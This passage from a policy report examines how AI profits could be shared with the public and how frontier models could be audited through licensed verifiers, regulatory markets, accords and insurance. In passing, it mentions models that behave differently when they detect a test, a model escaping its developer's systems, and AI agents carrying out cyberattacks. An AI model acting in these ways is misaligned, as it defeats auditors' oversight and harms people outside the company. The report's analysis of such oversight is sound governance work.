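A tax on profit fits the purpose best because it takes money only from companies that have gained. But it may raise little for years. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic's prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion. According to Financial Express, the loss was for the first half of 2026, and $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash charge caused by a rise in Anthropic's valuation. Without such charges, Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million. American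 companies can also use past losses to reduce the tax on later profits.

A government can tax a company's capital before the company makes a profit. It could tax data centres and chips each year, or take shares in the company. If a company with 100 shares issues another 100 to a public fund, the public owns half the company without the company paying any cash. The existing owners bear the cost, because their stake falls from 100% to 50%.

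A tax on computing use would charge for chip time or for tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI companies could pay perhaps 3% of their revenue from model use to the government. On $135 billion of revenue, that would raise about $4 billion, or $15 per adult. The tax would raise money immediately, but a hospital that lost money on its use of AI would face the same charge as a profitable bank. A company that ran a freely available model on its own computers might avoid a tax on token sales.

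### Alaska's Permanent Fund

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from the earnings of its Permanent Fund since 1982. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into the fund. The state may invest these royalties but not spend them. A state-owned corporation invests the fund in shares, bonds and property around the world, partly through private managers. In 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for every resident.

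Since 2018, a formula has limited the legislature's withdrawals from the fund's earnings to about 5% of the fund's average value over recent years. The withdrawal was about $3.8 billion in the budget year that began in July 2025. Most of it paid for schools and other public services, and less than a fifth paid for the 2025 dividend of $1,000 per person.

The hardest legal question was who should receive the money. Alaska first planned to pay each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck down this plan in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) because it treated newer residents as lesser citizens. Alaska then paid all recipients the same amount. To qualify, a person must have lived in the state for a full calendar year and intend to stay. Children qualify, but people who spent part of the year in prison for a felony do not.

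A national fund that paid out 5% a year would need about $5.3 trillion to give each American adult $1,000 a year. Alaska's example also leaves out the most difficult step, which is securing a share of the industry's income. The state owned the land under its largest oilfield, so it could charge royalties as any landowner could. The US government doesn't own the AI companies, so it would have to tax them, buy their shares or persuade them to donate some.

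### Bills and proposals in 2026

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time tax of 50%, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). He estimates that the fund holding this stock would be worth nearly $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would be about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for every American, including children.

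The estimate depends on companies much larger than the leading AI start-ups. If a half stake in the taxed companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth $14 trillion in total, whereas Anthropic was valued at $965 billion at the time. At the same 5% payout, half of Anthropic would provide each American only about $70 a year. The fund would probably also have to sell shares to pay its dividend, because few technology companies pay dividends close to 5%.

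Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would lose no money if AI companies' shares crashed. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a family that relied on the dividend, or a school that relied on the fund, would still feel the loss.

The bill would also give the public a say in how the companies are run. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares to block decisions it thought harmful. A fund meant only to share money could hold non-voting shares. Critics quoted in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* point out that Norway's oil fund, which Sanders admires, owns at most 10% of any public company.

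The $200 million threshold would also lead some companies to stay small, split up or grow somewhere else. A start-up with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but after another $1 million it would owe half its stock. A tax that rose gradually would avoid this.

The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June (Universal Asset Owners, *The State Buys In*). TAG24 gives it virtually no chance of passing. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren has separately called for a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs.

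President Trump prefers voluntary stakes. The White House had published no details by July, and TAG24 says officials disagree about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put them into investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants a sovereign wealth fund. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and points out that the government would profit whenever these companies grew. That could create a conflict of interest, because the government might also have to order them to slow down. Sanders's bill would create the same conflict with a much larger stake.

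The federal government has already bought shares in other industries. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals in Trump's second term. Analysts think some of them rest on untested legal authority. The government's $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel rose in value to as much as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks. Gains from these deals go to the Treasury, and residents receive no payments from them.

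AI companies have made proposals too. OpenAI published a policy paper in April that suggests taxing automated labour and creating a national wealth fund partly funded by AI companies, according to The Next Web (2026). The paper also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing applications for research grants of up to $100,000. Anthropic has also expressed support for sharing AI's gains broadly. These proposals are weak evidence of what the companies would accept, because a company risks little by endorsing a tax that no legislature is about to pass.

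### The Windfall Clause

A company can bind itself by contract to share its gains, without waiting for a tax. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. As with a progressive income tax, higher rates would apply to higher bands of profit. The bands are defined as percentages of world output, so they grow with the world economy.

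Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, about what it is now, and a company's profits equal 2% of it. Under their illustrative rates, the company would owe the following each year.

| Band of profit, as a share of world output | Profit in the band | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 2% | $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
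| Total | $2,400 billion | | $250.8 billion |

The total is 0.209% of world output and a little over 10% of the company's profits. It would nearly pay for the $1,000 dividend to American adults. The company would still keep 80 cents of each extra dollar, so unlike a start-up approaching Sanders's threshold, it would always have a reason to earn more.

Few companies earn close to $120 billion a year, where the clause's 1% rate begins. Some of the largest technology companies now do, but Anthropic and OpenAI earn far less. No frontier developer is known to have adopted the clause, and no one has paid anything under it.

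O'Keefe and colleagues argued that signing would be cheap because such profits were unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, they estimated the expected cost of the promise at about $650 million in present value, only about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

Their argument that the clause is lawful depends partly on the same low odds. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest, but courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. In 2005, for example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Those options would look absurdly generous for such a small company without accounting for how unlikely its success seemed at the time.

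This argument has weakened since 2019. Investors would not value a company at nearly $1 trillion if they thought it had only a 1% chance of enormous profits. If the chance in the example were 20%, the expected cost would be about $13 billion, and shareholders would be much more likely to object to such a promise than when enormous profits seemed unlikely.

A company might also try to avoid the clause, for example by moving profits to a subsidiary that never signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that careful drafting would solve only part of this problem and that taxation might be better overall. Their main defence of the clause is that it requires the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority. They also suggest that it could excuse a company once its taxes and donations together passed a reasonable limit.

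### Foundations, pledges and tokens

Company foundations already hold large stakes in AI. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of OpenAI's for-profit company in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protection against AI's risks. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American non-profits, or about 15 cents per American adult.

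Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. At the June valuation of $965 billion, that stake would be worth about $48 billion. If the fund spent 5% of that each year, it could pay each American adult about $9 a year. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund would get another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline the company had not yet disclosed, but only if the board agreed.

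The fund might pay people directly. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* quotes the company as considering "direct distributions to specific populations", along with large donations to non-profits. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that the fund still needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it, so it had paid nothing. Anthropic would also own the fund outright. Unlike a foundation with its own directors, the fund probably could not refuse a request from the company unless its rules gave someone else a veto.

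Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company says that this pledge, the fund and a programme that matches employees' donations will together devote roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes. At the June valuation, those shares would be worth about $190 billion. The founders' wealth was mostly in shares of a company that hadn't yet gone public, so their pledge can't have produced much cash by then. Anthropic's smaller programmes should lead to spending sooner. Fortune (2026) reports that it will pay the members of its Claude Corps, who work with non-profits, and give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each. That is at least $4 million in grants, plus wages and free use of its models.

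World, a project Sam Altman co-founded, pays people in its own cryptocurrency after a device photographs their eyes to check that they have not already signed up. People who joined when it launched in July 2023 could claim 25 tokens, worth about $50 at the time. Kenyans queued for hours to sign up before their government suspended the project the following month. Americans could not claim tokens until 2025.

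World has shown that a private body can build a list of recipients and pay them across borders, although regulators in several countries have objected to how it collects data. It hasn't shown that such a body can share the gains from AI, because the tokens it pays out are worth only what other people will pay for them, and none of that money comes from the profits of AI companies. An AI company could change this by giving World some of its profits to distribute, but World couldn't force it to.

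### Whether taxed companies would leave

Critics of AI taxes warn that companies will move to countries without them. The risk depends on what the government taxes. Profits are easy to move because a company can assign its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary for the right to use it. To limit this, more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals, but US-based companies won an exemption from its main parts in January 2026.

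A company can't move a data centre once it is built, but a tax on data centres would encourage the company to build the next one abroad. Existing companies can't easily escape a one-time tax on shares if it takes effect before they can leave, but founders who expect another such tax may start their next company elsewhere.

A tax on AI services sold to Americans would apply equally to sellers in San Francisco and Dublin, so neither would gain by moving. Customers rarely move to avoid a tax on software. However, sellers would pass some of the tax on through higher prices, so Americans would pay for part of their own dividend.

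The United States also has more leverage over AI companies than most countries. It can refuse to license exports of advanced chips, and it already treats some companies that reincorporate abroad as American for tax purposes. Moving would be hard for a frontier developer, which needs power, chips and specialised staff in one place. A small country that taxed AI developers heavily might lose them to other countries.

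### Whether governments would share the money

Another worry is that a government would collect the money and keep it. Alaska's experience partly supports this. In a 1999 vote, about 83% of Alaskans opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. But in 2016, when low oil prices had created a large deficit, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. The state supreme court ruled the next year that he could, because the dividend depended on the legislature's annual budget like any other spending. In 2025, Alaskans received $1,000 each, less than a third of what the formula in state law would have given them. The dividend was also $1,000 in 1982, and prices had more than tripled since then.

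Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and politicians reduced only the dividend. One state is not much evidence, but it suggests that a national fund meant to provide regular payments should have those payments protected in law as firmly as its principal.

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that rich countries built their welfare states partly to stave off socialist revolutions, at a time when employers needed workers and armies needed soldiers. If AI and robots replaced both workers and soldiers, the people in charge would no longer depend on everyone else and would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

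Alaska is a partial counterexample. Its government earns oil money without needing most residents to work in the oil industry, yet it pays them all a dividend because they vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whose labour has lost its value, provided the elections survive. It is also a reason to create a dividend while workers still have bargaining power.

Private givers can change their minds too. Anthropic's board could decline to add shares to its fund, and the company has already dropped its pledge on pausing development. Musk responded to the new fund by recommending that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. A direct gift would be harder to reverse than a promise to spend the money well.

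### People outside the country

Suppose American AI systems replace call-centre workers in Manila. The American companies' profits rise, and the US government taxes some of those profits. The Filipino workers have no legal claim on that revenue. Only Congress can decide how to spend it, and its members answer to American voters. The dividend in Sanders's bill would go to Americans, even though much of the companies' income comes from abroad. No international body has the power to tax the companies.

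The Philippines could tax AI services sold to its own residents, but this would raise little if its call centres' American clients bought AI systems in the United States instead. A larger country may also retaliate against such a tax. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

A moral claim is easier to make. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that models draw on centuries of human effort, much of it from outside the countries where AI companies are based. It also says profit-sharing should prevent a wider gap between leading and lagging nations, among other harms. Ho and colleagues also fear that most of the economic benefits could go to developed countries, and they propose an international partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI. That access could help poorer countries earn more, but it would not entitle them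 to a share of another country's tax revenue. Such an entitlement would require a treaty signed by the countries that host the AI companies.

Private money crosses borders more easily, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider a primary advantage of the Windfall Clause over most taxes. The $250.8 billion in the example would give each person about $30 a year if it were split equally among everyone in the world, or about $310 if it went only to the roughly 800 million people below the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. The clause could name these people as beneficiaries with a right to sue, but only if the company agreed to give them that right.

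## Standards, tests and audits under public licence

A company with the necessary skills can test another company's AI model if the owner gives it access, but it cannot tax its rivals or sign a treaty. The state's role in safety testing is therefore harder to define than its role in a dividend. The best-known design gives government a few decisions and leaves the rest to licensed private verifiers, called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

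### How the IVO design works

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which one body sets the safety standard, another builds the AI system and a third tests it. Fathom, the non-profit behind California's IVO law, says its money comes from philanthropists and none from corporations.

The government first chooses which outcomes it will accept, an approach that works best for common harms. If it allows at most one fraud a year for every 10,000 users of a model, a verifier can survey users to count the frauds.

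Catastrophes are too rare for verifiers to estimate their probability by counting them. After *n* trials without an accident, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the chance of an accident per trial is below about 3/*n*. Showing in this way that a model has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year would take about 3,000 model-years without one, or 150 years with 20 frontier models in use at any time. Verifiers therefore have to use indirect evidence, such as whether a model can plan a cyberattack and how often its safeguards fail. Someone must decide how much of this evidence is enough, and a government that leaves that decision to verifiers lets them make part of the value choice it was supposed to make itself.

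Government then licenses verifiers that can show expertise and independence. The verifiers write tests, run them on developers' models and certify the developers that pass. They compete for business, which should encourage them to find cheaper and better tests.

In return, developers get some legal protection. A private certificate may persuade customers, but only a legislature or a court can limit an injured stranger's claim against the developer, so this step needs state authority no matter who does the testing.

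Government can also revoke a verifier's licence, which is a serious threat because developers have much less reason to pay for a certificate that no longer helps them in court.

### Regulatory markets and Ball's opt-in scheme

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an earlier version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Every company in a regulated field, including Anthropic, would have to choose a licensed private regulator, but could compare regulators on cost and efficiency and switch between them.

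Ball credits that paper as one of his main inspirations but makes participation voluntary.

| | Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Ball's opt-in scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have a private regulator? | Yes, but it can choose and switch | No |
| Who decides how safe is safe enough? | Government, by setting outcomes | Mainly the private regulator, which publishes its own technical standards |
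| Why would a developer take part? | The law requires it | Certified developers get protection from some lawsuits |
| State power needed | Compel and punish; grant legal status | Grant legal status, including the legal protection |

Under Ball's plan, a commission of officials and outside appointees licenses several private regulators, which audit their developers once a year. If a customer misuses a certified developer's model and harms someone, the victim can no longer sue the developer unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

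This protection would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer misused a model and Ball would keep developers liable when a model escapes from their own systems and causes harm. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. A certificate under Ball's scheme would probably not have helped OpenAI in that case either.

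A voluntary scheme also attracts developers only if they fear the lawsuits it protects them from. Ball thinks those lawsuits are a bad idea, and compares them to suing a phone company because someone used a telephone to commit fraud. If courts come to agree with him, developers will have little reason to join. Hadfield and Clark's market doesn't have this weakness because it is compulsory. It would also cover the developers most opposed to having a regulator, who may be the ones who need it most.

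Ball sees the choice between private regulation and the courts as a market test. But developers would make that choice, and they would choose what suits them, which may not best protect everyone else.

Ball answers the worry that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. If the commission revokes a private regulator's licence, every developer certified by that regulator loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose the protection is worth $500 million a year to a developer, and a lenient regulator would save it $20 million a year in compliance costs. Choosing the lenient regulator would lose the developer money on average if it raised the yearly chance of losing the protection by more than four percentage points.

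The incentive works only if developers believe the commission would revoke a verifier's licence. If one verifier certifies four of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits on the same day, and officials might settle for a warning. American prosecutors faced a similar problem after the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which they had charged over its work for Enron, collapsed in 2002 and left four big firms to audit nearly all large companies. When one of the four, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors agreed to a settlement, partly because they feared losing another firm. The commission would need several capable verifiers before it could credibly threaten any of them.

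### Ball's doubts about a central regulator

Ball's political argument comes from public choice economics, which treats officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with their own interests. He accepts that AI companies could capture a central regulator, but thinks many other groups would try too. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies, which are powerful groups. A single agency with broad authority would give them one place to lobby for rules that make AI less useful. For example, they might ask it to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

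He also wrote in 2025 that technology companies had rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. That looks less reassuring after AI companies asked for an antitrust exemption in 2026.

Ball also argues on practical grounds that government would be bad at the job. Regulating AI will probably require AI tools, and agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Congress may also fail to fund an agency even when both parties support its work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces chip export controls with too little money and outdated computer systems. Companies might also hesitate to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them. He concedes that hiring may be less of a problem than people assume, since the British and American governments' AI safety institutes recruited able experts.

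These are good reasons not to have one agency write and run every test, but they give less support to Ball's alternative, because his commission is also a public body that Congress could underfund and lobbyists could pressure. Ball limits the harm this could do by giving the commission narrow powers. It could license private regulators, investigate them and revoke their licences, but not make broad rules. However, it would still have to detect when a private regulator was ignoring violations, and if it had no testers of its own, it would learn this mainly from accidents.

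### Judges whom developers choose and pay

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most IVO proposals, the developer selects and pays the organisation that certifies it. An IVO that refuses to certify a developer may lose that client to a competitor, so competition, which is meant to improve verifiers, can also make them more lenient.

Under California's SB 813, an IVO may charge a developer market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This addresses the crudest form of the problem but doesn't remove the pressure to keep a client. An auditor that earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep its business for ten years has up to $30 million at stake.

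Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reports. METR has no shareholders, so a for-profit auditor would presumably feel this pressure more.

Credit rating agencies are the usual example of how private evaluators can fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. The agencies had reputations to protect, and some had government recognition, but this did not make their ratings reliable.

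AI Frontiers proposes replacing IVOs with mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge a developer's risk. A less drastic option is to keep IVOs but not let developers choose which one audits them.

### The Gujarat experiment

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested that solution in the Indian state of Gujarat and describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the state's pollution regulator, which could order the factory to close.

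The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. The economists and the regulator left 240 factories under the old rules. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was fixed and high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly. Independent engineers also repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

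Auditors under the old rules reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The engineers' measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had invented them.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Some auditors audited factories in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory hadn't hired them. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, rather than a few dishonest auditors.

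Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction compared with the normal differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

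The economists changed several rules at once, so it is hard to tell from their results how well random assignment would work without the repeat measurements. The fall in pollution may also have depended on the regulator's penalties. If nobody had been able to close a factory, auditors might still have become more honest without the factories becoming any cleaner.

### From smokestacks to AI models

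The finding about incentives probably applies to AI too, because AI auditors have the same reason to please a client that the Gujarati auditors had, and each AI client is worth far more to them. Private auditors did the work in both groups of the experiment, and they did it much better when someone other than the client assigned and paid them. Volokh's imaginary defender of private provision could propose the same arrangement to deal with lenient testers.

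The main problem in Gujarat was dishonesty, since any competent engineer could measure the smoke from a chimney. An honest AI auditor can still be wrong, because two good teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. This makes it harder to pay AI auditors for accuracy. A second team could rerun a sample of tests on the same version of a model, which would catch auditors who misreported a result but would not show whether they had run the right test.

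The AI market is also much smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of auditors, so random assignment could break up close relationships between them. There are only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps as few organisations able to audit them thoroughly. If three auditors rotate among six developers, each will see the same clients again within a few years. Some auditors will have former colleagues at the developer they are checking. Developers will also be reluctant to show secrets to an auditor they didn't choose, although a confidentiality agreement would help.

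Developers could already fund auditors centrally without public money, by paying into a common pool and letting a university assign the auditors. But a developer that was assigned a strict auditor could leave the agreement, whereas a factory in Gujarat could not avoid its yearly audit.

In November 2026, a panel of four experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting developers choose their auditors, according to CalMatters. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel included Hadfield, a founder of the regulatory markets idea.

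### Stockbrokers and nuclear operators

Two older American arrangements also prevent companies from choosing their inspectors. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) are private bodies funded by the industries they oversee. Neither competes for clients, so neither risks losing a company to a more lenient inspector.

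FINRA's power comes from statute. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members, and since 1983 it has required nearly every broker that deals with the public to join one. FINRA can fine its members and ban them from the business. A broker that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a chemical company could leave its trade association and stay in business.

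The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its punishments and can withdraw its registration. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a preliminary ruling on a case brought by Alpine Securities, that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the commission had reviewed the decision, because the court suspected that a private body had too much government power. A law that let IVOs shut down AI developers might face the same challenge unless a public agency could review each shutdown first.

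INPO has no such statute behind it. Nuclear operators founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every operator of a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other operators, visit each plant and give it a confidential grade. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of its member companies, so a poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of his peers. Joseph Rees called his book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

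The Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides the public power behind INPO. Nobody may run a reactor without a licence from the commission, which can order a plant to close. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was to blame, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO could judge the managers in more detail than a federal agency would, but the board listened partly because the commission had already closed its plant.

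The INPO model would need changes for AI. Confidential grades encourage operators to be candid, but the public has to trust the institute that bad plants improve. American voters might accept this from a nuclear industry overseen by a licensing agency, but they have less reason to accept it from AI developers, which do not need a federal licence to train or release a model.

FINRA is the better precedent for binding a developer that does not want to join, because membership is compulsory. But it does not guarantee competent inspection. FINRA, its predecessor and the Securities and Exchange Commission all repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm and failed to discover his Ponzi scheme, the largest known.

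### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
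2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The Accord creates no legal requirements and no penalties for companies that ignore it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The Accord has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies promised instead to meet regularly and agree on standards.

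According to CNA (2026), the signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then.

Under this timetable, auditors could start work before the companies have settled the standards they will be audited against. This could be useful if the auditors help to write demanding standards, but it could also let a company choose an auditor and then agree with it on lenient ones.

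Each company picks its own auditor, and the auditor reports to that company's board. A board committee may be a weak check when one person controls the company. For example, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him.

The Accord still gives outsiders some ways to hold companies to their commitments. The dates are public, so journalists can ask each company in January who its auditor is. A company that falsely tells customers an independent auditor has checked its controls might also be breaking existing laws against deceptive business practices. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), which makes it harder for them to argue later that audits are impossible.

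### What happened to California's SB 813

The legislative record shows that Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 and that it became law as chapter 179, although AI Frontiers writes that it failed in the 2026 session. The date and chapter number appear in both the chaptered text (the version filed as law) on GovBuddy and the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Newsom also refers to signing the legislation in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

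The mistake is understandable because the part of the bill that AI Frontiers describes did fail. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models. CalMatters' record also includes a version under which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions. Under the final law, the fact that a developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

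Nobody yet knows how much this wording will help developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour. But an audit could hurt a developer in court if the auditor found a fault that the developer didn't fix, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client not to ask for one.

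SB 813 therefore contains only part of the IVO design. California will decide who qualifies as an IVO, and can suspend or end that status for reasons such as a conflict of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. But the law sets no safety outcomes for AI models, and each applicant proposes its own tests and measures. The law also states that developers need not hire an IVO.

AB 1405, the companion law, is stricter with auditors than SB 813 is with developers. According to Mondaq, from January 2029 anyone in California who sells an audit of AI controls needed to comply with state law must first register with the state. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also may not assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past year.

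In an executive order, Newsom told officials to publish the requirements for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the law's deadline. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date the auditor registry opens.

In November, the governor's panel recommended that the state fill in the missing steps by setting baseline standards and requiring independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It also recommended letting officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, Random Lengths News reports. From 7 December, California legislators could introduce bills to do this.

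### Connecticut, Illinois and Congress

Connecticut's pilot is closer to Fathom's model. AI Frontiers reports that a law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs over several years. Their certificates will help developers in court without fully protecting them. With so few IVOs, the state can watch each one closely but may struggle to replace one that performs badly. Participation is voluntary, so the pilot will show whether limited legal protection attracts any frontier developers. Virginia has so far only told a state commission to study the idea.

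Illinois requires covered developers to undergo audits. In California or Connecticut, a developer can decline an audit if it decides the legal benefits are too small.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply a similar duty nationwide. It would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit how they manage risk. The IVOs would report to federal overseers, whereas auditors under the White House Accord report to the company's own board and must rely on directors to act on anything alarming they find. But according to AI Frontiers, developers would typically still choose their auditors, which is the problem that Gujarat solved. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

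### Work that needs no licence

Private bodies already do much of what these laws would license. METR and similar organisations evaluate frontier models by agreement with the developers. Anthropic has let outside evaluators into the company, though no law required it. Ball notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which developers share safety information.

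Private bodies also set standards. The International Organization for Standardization, a non-governmental federation of national standards bodies, publishes ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within organisations. Auditors can certify companies against it in any country. The American accountants' association has a similar scheme for data security, SOC 2. These standards mostly concern a company's procedures, so a company could meet them and still release a dangerous model. But California will let IVOs reuse earlier audits that satisfy substantially similar requirements, so the state expects to build on this private work.

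METR doesn't need a licence to discover that a model can help someone attack a power grid, or to publish the finding if its contract with the developer permits it. It would need the state's help if the developer refused it access to the model, or released the model despite the finding.

Licensing could reduce private auditing. Registration takes time and money, and a small university group may decide it isn't worth the trouble. California's ban on unregistered auditors applies only to audits of controls that state law requires, so an unregistered group could still test a model for dangerous capabilities after 2029. If the legislature makes those tests compulsory too, as the governor's panel recommends, it will have to decide whether unregistered researchers may keep running them.

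## Insurance and liability

A company that insures an AI developer has to pay when the developer harms someone, so it has a financial reason to check how careful the developer is. The insurer can do part of a regulator's job without state authority. But developers need a reason to buy insurance, and whether they have one depends heavily on the law.

### How insurers regulate

An insurer can charge a careless developer more, or make it pay the first part of any loss. It can demand safeguards before it sells a policy, inspect the developer while the policy runs, and reject a claim if the developer broke the policy's terms. It can also refuse cover, which may stop a business as effectively as a ban. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report sponsored by Fathom, gives the example of Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil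 ports require tankers to have insurance, so when the United States and its allies cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude in 2012, Iran's exports plummeted.

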